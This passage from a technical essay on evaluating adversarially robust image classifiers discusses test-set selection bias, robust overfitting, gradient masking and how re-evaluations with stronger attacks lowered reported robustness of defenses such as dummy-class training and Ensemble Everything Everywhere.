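When two models with 50% accuracy agree in this way on 85% of images, their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Among 100 such models, the winner's excess calculated earlier is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.7}$, which reduces it from 1.25 points to about 0.7. Versions of one defense that differ only in one or two settings may agree even more often. At 97.5% agreement, the excess would be about 0.3 points.

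Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. At 75.6% accuracy, the standard bound allows 257,397 models, all fixed in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Robust accuracy benchmarks allow far fewer models because they use fewer images and their scores are closer to 50%. With 10,000 images and 50% accuracy, one point is only two standard errors, and the standard bound allows one model.

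Evidence from outside image classification is also fairly reassuring. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, shows participants a public score on one part of the test data during a contest and uses a private score on another part for the final ranking. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and final rankings across 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, plots the contests with the largest average differences between public and private scores and warns that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. These contests show that the problem can occur, but not how often, because they were chosen for their large differences.

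### Robust accuracy on new images

Recht and colleagues used their new test sets to measure ordinary accuracy. They included one defense, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, and its ordinary accuracy on the new images lay almost exactly on the line for the other models. That result doesn't directly show how accurate the network is under attack.

For robust accuracy, the main evidence is the correlation that Croce and colleagues found between AutoAttack scores on the original CIFAR-10 images and on the new CIFAR-10.1 images. But a correlation is a poor measure of selection bias, because it doesn't reflect the average drop or the slope. If three defenses' scores fell from 40%, 50% and 60% to 34%, 42% and 50%, the correlation would be perfect, even though the best defense lost ten points and the worst lost six.

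Knowing the slope would help, but a slope below 1 would not mean the same thing for robust accuracy as it does for ordinary accuracy. Suppose selection had not raised any scores, and attacked images became harder by the same 0.45 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale that fits ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defense with 40% robust accuracy on the old images would get about 24% on the new ones, and a defense with 66% would get about 48.5%, which gives a slope of 0.94. The same change in difficulty produces a much steeper slope for ordinary accuracy because those scores are close to 100%, where the change adds few errors to the strongest models. Researchers looking for selection bias in robust accuracy should therefore compare scores after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, or use reference models with similar robust accuracy.

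The correlation also depends mostly on large differences between models. Two neighbours on the leaderboard may be only a few tenths of a point apart, which is well within the selection bias a team could introduce by trying 100 versions. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, too few to determine which model is better in most such cases.

### Robust overfitting

In the literature on adversarial training, "overfitting" often refers to a different problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that networks become less robust to attacks on test images if adversarial training goes on too long, an effect they call robust overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network's measured robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept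 improving on attacked training images. When they continued training an ImageNet model that other researchers had released, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The network in these experiments has overfitted to its training images, which has hurt its accuracy on the test images. Selection has not inflated the final 48.6%. In general, a large gap between training accuracy and test accuracy is no reason to distrust the test score. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning requires more training data than ordinary learning. If they are right, a large gap could appear even when nobody has used the test set to choose a model.

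Robust overfitting, however, gives developers a strong incentive to select on test images. During training, they save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and on CIFAR-10 choosing the right one can raise robust accuracy by eight points. Much of the apparent advantage of newer training methods came from when their developers stopped training. Rice and colleagues found that the published result for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, relied heavily on choosing an early checkpoint by its test performance. When they reran TRADES, its best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 55.9% and its final one 49.4%. They then chose a checkpoint for ordinary PGD training in the same way and got 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% that the developers of TRADES had reported.

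To measure how much choosing a checkpoint on test images inflates its robust accuracy, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on those instead. It scored 53.1% on the test set, while the checkpoint with the highest test score reached 53.3%. The second checkpoint could not have scored lower, because it was chosen for its test score, but part of the 0.2-point difference may reflect a real advantage. Selection on test images therefore seems to have inflated the score very little. However, the experiment covers only one choice within one training run, and years of choosing designs on the same test set could inflate scores more.

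### Remedies for selection

The least demanding remedy is to hold out a validation set, as Rice and colleagues did with 2% of the training data. This prevents selection on the test set only for choices that the team makes using the validation set. If the team trains five designs, picks a checkpoint for each on validation images, and then publishes the design with the best test score, it has still selected on the test set. The same happens across a field when researchers build on whichever published method scored highest.

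A private test set protects further against overfitting because developers never see the images. For example, almost 2,000 participants entered the Higgs boson challenge on Kaggle. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team at the top of the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but it came eighth on the private data.

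Private test data become less useful as organizers report more scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A hundred tasks are very few for so many scores. On 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, so the best of 10,000 equally good entries with independent errors would score about 19 points above its true accuracy. Actual entries resemble one another, so the real figure is smaller.

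Limiting submissions, or reporting scores through something like the Ladder, slows this leak. Neither method can do much for CIFAR-10, because its test images are public. Developers can run AutoAttack on their own computers as often as they like and submit only the best version, so the leaderboard can have far fewer entries than the number of versions tested. For either method to work, RobustBench would need images that developers do not have. Its maintainers already run the attack on submitted models, which would make this change easier.

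Testing existing models on fresh images removes selection bias from their scores, at least until developers start tuning on those images too. Fresh images can also change the distribution, as happened with both test sets that Recht and colleagues built. Comparing many models partly separates this change from selection bias. A cleaner solution is to collect a large set at the start, split it at random, and hide one part for later. Something close to this is possible for robust accuracy on ImageNet, because RobustBench's 5,000 images are a random subset of the validation set. Another 5,000 drawn at random from the remainder would be equally difficult on average. A defense that does much better on the leaderboard's images than on the others has probably gained from selection on that subset. This check would not detect selection on the validation set as a whole, which many ImageNet developers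 have used for tuning.

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, avoid new images altogether. Their method checks whether a classifier's ordinary error rate depends on the test images, and it uses adversarial examples only as a tool. It leaves misclassified images unchanged. For correctly classified images, it looks for a small shift of the picture that makes the classifier fail. The error rate on the resulting images is naturally higher, so the method corrects it with weights:

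$$\hat R_g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)\neq y_i\big]\,h(x'_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of test images, $x'_i$ is image $i$ after this step, and $h(x'_i)$ is the ratio of how often such an image occurs naturally to how often it occurs after the alterations. Suppose the classifier gets an image wrong, and the method changes one other, equally common image into it. The misclassified image then occurs twice as often as it does naturally, so each occurrence counts as half an error.

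If the classifier does not depend on the test images, the weighted error and the ordinary test error are both unbiased estimates of the same error rate, so they should be close. If developers have fitted the classifier to those images, the ordinary test error is too low. The weighted error should be less affected because it includes altered images that nobody used for tuning. A large enough difference between the two errors is therefore evidence of overfitting.

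Werpachowski and colleagues applied this test to two ImageNet architectures, VGG16 and ResNet50. It detected their dependence on the training images with near certainty but found no sign of overfitting to the test images. This agrees with the results of Recht and colleagues and does not require new photographs. A negative result is limited evidence, however, because when Werpachowski and colleagues deliberately overfitted a classifier to its test set in a synthetic problem, the method reliably detected the overfitting only if the alterations were neither too small nor too large. The method also assumes that a slightly shifted photograph is about as likely to occur as the original. Extending it to robust accuracy would mean running an attack on every image to decide whether the classifier fails, and any adversarial examples that the attack missed would distort both estimates.

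None of these remedies closes an attack gap, because they change the images or how developers use them, not the attack. Keeping the images private does not help because AutoAttack's code is public, so developers can run it on training images until they find a design that defeats it. Choosing between designs on a validation set can even favour such a design if the team scores them with the same attack.

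## How a defense comes to defeat a particular optimizer

A team can unintentionally build a defense that defeats the attack used to evaluate it, by keeping whichever changes to a network's training, architecture or output raise its score.

### Training against a one-step attack

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images, so a ten-step PGD attack adds ten gradient calculations per batch. Replacing PGD with FGSM cuts this to one, but training then lowers the loss only at the point where FGSM's single step lands, not at the points between there and the original image.

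The network can lower this loss by becoming more robust. It can also do so by bending the loss surface so that FGSM's jump lands somewhere harmless. In an invented example, let $s$ be the fraction of the jump completed, and suppose that the correct class leads the best wrong class by

$$\text{lead}(s)=1-6s(1-s).$$

At the original image, $s=0$, the lead is 1 and falling steeply, so FGSM moves in this direction. Its single step ends at $s=1$, where the lead is back to 1 and the classifier is right. The lead is negative between about $s=0.21$ and $s=0.79$. PGD, with a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, finds an adversarial example on its first step, at $s=0.25$, where the lead is −0.125.

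Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Accuracy against FGSM keeps rising during training, while accuracy against PGD can collapse to about zero within one pass over the training images. One-step training can work well if it avoids the collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point in the allowed region and trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

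The random start does not reliably prevent the problem. Uesato and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which one-step training led to gradient masking unless the attack started from a random perturbation. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in 2020 that networks could still collapse with a random start. They found that it helped mainly by making the perturbations smaller. They also saw the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it does not require a very deep model. Their remedy penalizes differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, which keeps FGSM's straight-line assumption roughly true. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, which proposes another remedy, still describes the collapse as "poorly understood".

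Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect, since an ordinary PGD attack exposes it. Other defenses also defeat PGD.

### Gradients that do not lead to adversarial examples

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns during training from masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, which it calls obfuscated gradients. It describes three causes of obfuscated gradients: a component may have no useful derivative, randomness may change the gradient from one run to the next, or a very deep calculation may make the gradient vanish or explode.

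The k-winners-take-all activation by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and has no useful derivative. When the image changes, one unit can replace another among the $k$ largest, which makes the layer's output jump. The gradient describes only how the output changes while the same units remain the largest, so it contains no information about the jump. Xiao and colleagues say they chose the activation for this property.

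Consider a layer with two units and $k=1$. Let $t$ be the change to one pixel, limited to 0.1 in either direction, and let the units have the values

$$u_1=1+3t,\qquad u_2=1.05+t.$$

Suppose the correct class leads by $u_2$ when unit 2 wins and trails by $u_1$ when unit 1 wins. At $t=0$ unit 2 wins, so the lead is $u_2 = 1.05+t$. A gradient attack therefore lowers $t$ until it reaches −0.1, where the lead is 0.95 and the classifier is still right. If the attack had raised $t$ past 0.025, unit 1 would have won and the lead would have dropped at once to about −1.08.

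More PGD steps would not help here, because each one pushes $t$ in the same direction. FAB-T, which estimates where the label changes by extending the local linear approximation, would place the boundary at $t=-1.05$, more than ten times the permitted distance. But a random guess within the limit would succeed 37.5% of the time. This fits AutoAttack's results on the real defense, where FAB-T failed on every image and Square Attack did best.

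Gradients can also be misleading in a network with no discontinuities. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a path that carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier's weights and adversarially trained only the front end, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass over the data. The front end still returned almost the same image it received, and ordinary accuracy barely changed, but the combined network became very hard to attack with gradient-based methods. They repeated this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with several architectures, and it worked every time.

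The following results are for ResNet-18 classifiers with ordinary training, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each ensemble uses one of its three networks, selected at random, for every prediction or gradient. The attack in the last column uses the classifier's gradient, ignoring the front end.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD ignoring the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
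| One network with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random ensemble | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end defeats PGD. The random ensemble defeats Square Attack, since a change that the attack tries may seem to help only because a different network classified the image. Combining the two defenses defeats both attacks, although the networks have almost no robustness.

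Boytsov and colleagues then put front ends on classifiers adversarially trained with a small perturbation limit of 2/255. Under attacks at 8/255, a random ensemble of these scored 90.8% against AutoAttack and 18.2% against an adaptive attack, each with a margin of error under four points. "AutoAttack" here means the package's version for randomized models, whose attacks average gradients over many random draws, with Square Attack added at the end.

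The adaptive attack makes adversarial examples for the classifier without the front end, then feeds them to the complete model. This works because the front end passes them on nearly unchanged.

It may seem odd that a function can return almost the same image and still ruin the gradient, but a function's values do not determine its slope so tightly. Take

$$f(x)=x+0.001\sin(5000x).$$

This function never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an image file. Its derivative, $1+5\cos(5000x)$, ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. If such a function processed every pixel, PGD would move nearly half of them the wrong way. Boytsov and colleagues don't identify what in their front end causes this, but they checked for numerical errors and found other signs of masking. For example, their models kept some accuracy even when the attack could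 change every pixel to any value, which should reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero.

Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. For networks trained at 2/255, the ensemble had 64% accuracy under PGD, while its members averaged 30%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 29%, so averaging the gradients was enough to overcome the randomness when the gradients were informative.

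RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so these ensembles could not have entered its leaderboard. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on such models, and the package gives a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. Their ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the best leaderboard entry they listed.

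### An attack with the wrong objective

An attack can have good gradients and still fail if it optimizes the wrong objective. Adversarial training normally teaches a network to give an attacked image the same label as the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this requirement is too strict and lowers ordinary accuracy. Their defense doubles the number of outputs by adding a "dummy" class for each of the $K$ real classes. Training steers unaltered images mainly towards the real class and attacked images towards its dummy. At test time, a final step converts any dummy prediction back to its real class, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat".

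Adding dummy classes to PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. The robustness gain is almost 12 points, while Wang and colleagues themselves put the field's recent progress at about one point a year.

Number the outputs so that class $y$ has the dummy $y+K$. A standard attack on an image of class $y$ counts as successful when

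$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i<0,$$

where $i$ runs over all $2K$ outputs. Because of the final step, however, the complete classifier is wrong only when

$$\max(z_y,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0.$$

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. After an attack, the outputs for the real classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the outputs for their dummies are 3, 0.5 and 0. The first expression is $2-3=-1$, so the attack has met the standard condition. The second is $3-1=2$, so the classifier still gives the right answer. The largest output belongs to the dummy of class 1, which the final step converts back to class 1.

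A standard attack tends to end up in the dummy class because training has made the dummy the easiest output to raise. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify this as why AutoAttack overestimates the defense in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once it meets the standard success condition, so its later attacks may never look for a change that would fool the complete classifier.

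Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with its default settings and random starting points. They assumed that the attacker could see all $2K$ outputs but did not know the final conversion. They consider the conversion outside the usual white-box knowledge because it is not part of the network's computation. They add that a developer could shuffle the dummies, so an attacker would have to query the model to work out the pairs.

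This is a weak basis for the score. Carlini and colleagues reject threat models in which the attacker does not know the defense. In the main experiments, the training label for an unaltered image also puts a weight of 0.75 on the real class and 0.25 on its dummy, so an attacker who did not know the pairing could probably find it by running a few ordinary images through the network and seeing which dummy output rises.

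Yu and colleagues wrote an attack for the second condition. It divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, to avoid rounding problems, and then maximizes

$$\alpha\,L(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\tilde z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, $\tilde z$ are the rescaled logits and $c$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. When the real class is ahead of its dummy, the attack works mostly on the real class. When the dummy is ahead, it works mostly on the dummy. It stops only when some other class has overtaken both.

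In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that this attack cut the defense's accuracy from 58.61% to 32.01% in 100 steps. A 1,000-step version that also targets specific wrong classes cut it to 29.52%. They attacked three versions of the defense on two datasets. The table compares their results with the AutoAttack scores that Wang and colleagues reported for the same training methods without dummy classes. MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training.

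| Accuracy (%) | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, 1,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

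In all six cases the dummy classes appear to have made the network less robust. The scores without dummies are also only upper bounds, but a better attack would have to lower them by at least 6.9 points, and in one case by 17.2, to reverse this conclusion.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because a chart in the same paper gives different ones for a defense with the same description, dataset and limit: 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the 1,000-step attack. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the fall is about 30 points in both versions.

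An evaluator might have found much of this gap without a new loss by building the conversion into the model, giving it $K$ outputs, $Z_k=\max(z_k,z_{k+K})$. The standard success condition for these outputs is the second condition above, so AutoAttack would optimize for the right condition. It might still search less well than the tailored attack, because the gradient of a maximum depends only on the larger of the two values. Yu and colleagues found that their attack was weaker when $\alpha$ switched abruptly between the two outputs than when it changed smoothly.

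Wang and colleagues had tried to get around the defense with ten-step PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The defense's accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack, and they concluded that targeted attacks were no more dangerous. But one random target is a weak test for any model. Plain PGD training scored 73.02% under the same targeted attack and 51.81% under the untargeted one. The defense was therefore 13 points ahead of plain PGD training under the untargeted attack, but almost three points behind when the attack aimed at another real class.

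Wang and colleagues had also seen an early version overfit to its training attack. When they labelled unaltered images purely as real and attacked images purely as dummy, accuracy was surprisingly high under ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Starting the dummy-class training too early produced an accuracy gap of up to 20 points between the two attacks. They responded by splitting the label of unaltered images between the two classes and starting the dummy-class training later. These changes were sensible, but because they tested with AutoAttack, their results could only help them avoid weaknesses that AutoAttack detects.

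An older defense failed for a similar reason. Song and colleagues used a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to flag improbable images as attacks. Uesato and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary images, and it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples that were not designed to evade it. They then added the image's improbability to the quantity that PGD minimizes. The detector caught none of the new adversarial examples, and the generative model assigned many of them a higher probability than the original images.

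### Adversarial examples from an undefended model

Evaluators sometimes attack one model and test the resulting adversarial images on another. Liao and colleagues' high-level guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They trained it to make the classifier's logits on a cleaned adversarial example match those on the original image. The denoiser won a 2017 competition with over 100 attacks, none of which had access to the defenses.

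Their "white-box" evaluation made adversarial examples for $m$ and then fed them to the combined model $m(t(x))$. In Uesato and colleagues' replication on ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, the defense scored 75% under this attack. Both networks are differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues then ran PGD on the combined model, and accuracy fell to 0%.

A two-pixel example shows how the original attack could miss so much. Let the changes to the pixels be $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and let the correct class lead in the undefended model by $1-3a-b$. The best attack on this model sets both changes to 1, which brings the lead to −3. Now add a denoiser that subtracts the average of the two changes from each. It removes this perturbation completely, and the lead returns to 1. But the lead of the combined model is

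$$1-3\,\frac{a-b}{2}-\frac{b-a}{2}=1-a+b,$$

which falls to −1 when $a=1$ and $b=-1$. PGD on the combined model would find this change easily, because the gradient points straight at it. An attack on the undefended model would not try it, since the other change works better there.

With Boytsov and colleagues' front end, the results were reversed. PGD on the combined model failed, and adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier succeeded. Their front end leaves adversarial examples almost unchanged, whereas the guided denoiser learned to remove the perturbations that fool the undefended model. An evaluator who used only one of the two methods would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the defenses.

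### The record of re-evaluations

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-evaluated five defenses, including the guided denoiser, and broke four of them. The earlier scores for those four came from adversarial examples made on another model, usually the classifier without its defense. Two of the four had missing or vanishing gradients, so the re-evaluation used SPSA, which can attack a complete model without computing its gradient. SPSA shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount, measures the difference in loss between this shift and the opposite one, and averages many such measurements to estimate a direction in which to change the image.

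Athalye and colleagues independently studied four of the same defenses in the same year. The table shows both sets of results. The two teams used different limits for the ImageNet defenses, so the last two columns are not exact replications.

| Defense | Earlier attack (%) | Uesato and colleagues (%) | Athalye and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
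| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36 | about 1 | 0 |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75 | 0 | – |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones (CIFAR-10) | 75 | about 10 | 9 |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47 | 47 | 47 |

Adversarial training was the only one of the five defenses that Uesato and colleagues had not suspected of hiding adversarial examples from the attacks used to evaluate it. They attacked it with SPSA anyway, in case the network had learned a subtler form of gradient masking. SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 51% rather than 47%, and it broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. They called this "far from conclusive" evidence that PGD was close to the best possible attack on such networks. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only about three more points.

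Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. By their count, they completely circumvented six of these and partially circumvented one. By their figures, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The designers of several defenses had combined them with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defenses alone.

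The attack only partly defeated a defense for handwritten digits by Samangouei and colleagues, which kept 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues argue that the defense's underlying principle offers no protection, and that imperfections in the system hindered their attack. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other kept 15% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the usual limit.

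In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Several defenses were broken, but many models kept much of their robustness. The accuracy that remains under AutoAttack can still overstate a model's robustness. The k-winners-take-all network kept 18.50% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues later reduced that to nearly zero with an attack designed for the network.

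Much of the accuracy that survives these attacks seems to come from adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues' front ends show this most clearly. The adaptive attack left almost no accuracy when the classifier behind a front end had only ordinary training, but it left 15.2%, 32.6% and 43.6% when the classifier had been adversarially trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The dummy-class networks also began with adversarial training, which may explain why they kept about 30% to 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of falling to zero.

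New images hardly changed the ranking of the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested. New attacks, however, changed the ranking of defenses completely, because they lowered the accuracy of some by 30 to 75 points and barely affected adversarial training.

But the largest drops exaggerate the typical attack gap. Uesato and colleagues chose four of their five defenses because they expected them to fail, and Yu and colleagues designed their attack around a weakness they had identified in one kind of defense. Boytsov and colleagues built their ensembles to show how AutoAttack can fail, not to propose a defense. Three broken defenses appear in both the ICLR 2018 results and Uesato and colleagues' table, so the two sets of results are not independent.

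Recht and colleagues tested dozens of models without first looking for signs of overfitting. Croce and Hein's survey is the closest equivalent for attacks, although it covers only models from published papers, and papers with unusually high scores may be easier to publish. Its typical losses are much smaller than 75 points, but still large compared with the 0.2 points that Rice and colleagues measured when they used test images to choose a checkpoint, or the 1.5 points that selection might explain for the best ImageNet classifier.

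## Whether a new attack does for defenses what fresh data does for classifiers

Developers who suspect that a classifier has overfitted to its test images can collect new ones. A new attack might serve the same purpose for a defense. Athalye and colleagues write that if a team changes its defense after an evaluation, the next adaptive attack has to take the new version into account, so finishing with one last adaptive attack is analogous to evaluating a model on test data. The attacks that the team ran during development would then correspond to a validation set.

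A fresh test set works because the developers finish the model before anyone draws the images. The images are then drawn from the distribution on which the model is supposed to work, without regard to the model itself. The test score is therefore an unbiased estimate, with a known standard error, of the model's average accuracy over that distribution, which is what the developers want to know.

A final attack can meet the requirement about timing, since evaluators can wait until the defense is finished. The other requirements cause trouble.

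### Averages and worst cases

An evaluator might hold out ten attack programs at random from a collection of 100. Suppose a defense stops 99 of the 100 on every image and fails on every image against the last one. Its true robust accuracy is zero, because an attacker can use the program that works. But the held-out ten include that program only one time in ten, and otherwise the defense appears to lose no accuracy. Averaging over all 100 programs would not help either, because the result would be 99% of the defense's ordinary accuracy, which does not measure what a determined attacker could do.

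Real attacks aren't a random sample. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned and tested existing attacks only against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that the default settings will work badly on a new one. A second attack can also add little if it is too similar to the first. Their example is the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD without the random starting point.

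A held-out attack gives another upper bound on true robust accuracy, but nobody can calculate how far that bound is above the true value. The attack can still show that a defense has overfitted to the attack used in its training, as PGD does for networks trained with FGSM. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the same attack for training and testing, even if it is the strongest one known, because it may no longer be the strongest against a defense trained to resist it.

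Test images should be chosen independently of the classifier, because someone who knew which images it gets wrong could pick those and make its score too low. An attack, however, should depend on the defense as much as possible. Someone who has read the code of the staircase defense described earlier will ignore the staircase when computing gradients, while someone who hasn't may run PGD and find no adversarial examples. An attack written without any knowledge of the defense would be the closest equivalent of an independently drawn test set, and Carlini and colleagues consider such evaluations "of very limited utility".

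### Tuning the attack on the evaluation images

An evaluator may try hundreds of attack settings on the evaluation images and keep whichever breaks the most, although a developer who chose a defense in this way would get an inflated score. The difference is that every valid adversarial example proves its own failure. If the altered image is within the limit and a deterministic classifier gets it wrong, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came first. In the earlier notation,

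$$\min_{a} M(S,a)\;\ge\;R(S),$$

however many attacks $a$ the evaluator tries and however the evaluator chose them. Searching harder brings the measured figure closer to the true one and can never take it below.

The evaluation images may still be unusually hard or easy, so $R(S)$ can differ from robust accuracy over the whole distribution. But $R(S)$ doesn't depend on the attack, so tuning the attack cannot make that difference larger.

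Researchers do need fresh images or defenses to test claims about the attack itself. If they tune an attack on 1,000 images against one defense and then claim that it is generally stronger than PGD, its advantage may shrink on other images or defenses because they selected the attack using those 1,000 images. Carlini and colleagues recommend validating new attacks on other defenses, including some already known to be broken and some that researchers have deliberately broken. A comparison between two defenses can also mislead if the evaluator tuned the attack on only one of them.

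Because every adversarial example counts separately, an evaluator can combine attacks image by image. The following invented example has three images and two attacks:

| Image | Prediction under attack A | Prediction under attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Either attack alone leaves an accuracy of 67%. Reporting the stronger attack's result would also give 67%, even though the evaluator already has adversarial examples for two of the three images. Let $c_i(a)$ be 1 if the classifier is right about image $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting

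$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_i(a)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(a).$$

The first figure is never higher than the second. It corresponds to an attacker who may choose a different method for each image, which the threat model allows. AutoAttack's combined score is computed the same way.

### Attacks after a revision

The analogy with test data does hold when a team reuses an attack. If developers change a broken defense until the attack fails, the new version may be more robust or may only obstruct that attack, and rerunning the attack cannot show which. For example, Wang and colleagues revised their dummy-class defense after AutoAttack broke an early version. The final version did well against AutoAttack but not against an attack designed for the defense.

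An attack can lose its value much faster than a test set. A score on 10,000 images gives developers very little information about individual images, so they may need many rounds of selection to gain a point or two. An attack's code shows how the search works. If developers know that it follows gradients through a certain component, a single change to that component may stop it. The old attack keeps some value because any adversarial examples it finds for the revised defense are still valid, but its failures become less informative.

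Organizers can store fresh images for years, but nobody can tailor an attack to a defense that doesn't exist yet. Organizers could keep a general-purpose attack secret and publish only the altered images, which anyone could verify. Developers would find it harder to tune against an attack they couldn't run, but the attack would still have been written without knowledge of their defense.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

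In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense named Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and feeds them all to one network as a single input. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score all the classes, and an operation named CrossMax combines these scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, it outputs the third-highest resulting score, so one or two layers with extreme scores should have little influence.

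The defense seemed more promising than most. It did well under AutoAttack, and when an attacker optimized a blank image to look like a particular class, such as "cat", the result had recognizable cat features. Researchers had also seen this in networks that really were robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its developers' code. They then adapted their attack step by step, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each figure below is an average over ten runs because the defense is randomized.

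| Attack | Accuracy (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | – |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | The evaluation that the defense's developers had used |
| PGD | 54.0 | 500 ordinary PGD steps |
| PGD with transfer | 32.6 | Attack a copy without CrossMax, then test the images on the full defense |
| Averaged gradients | 27.5 | Average each gradient over several random draws |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | More steps, up to 100 random draws per gradient, and a different loss |

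Ordinary PGD was stronger than AutoAttack here. Zhang and colleagues think its large number of steps helped it work despite the noise. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, which made the network much easier to attack. Either CrossMax had been providing the robustness, or it had been masking gradients. To find out which, they ran the simpler network's adversarial examples on the full defense. Accuracy was 21 points lower than when they attacked the defense directly, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. An existing test of attack strength also indicated that the original evaluation was too weak.

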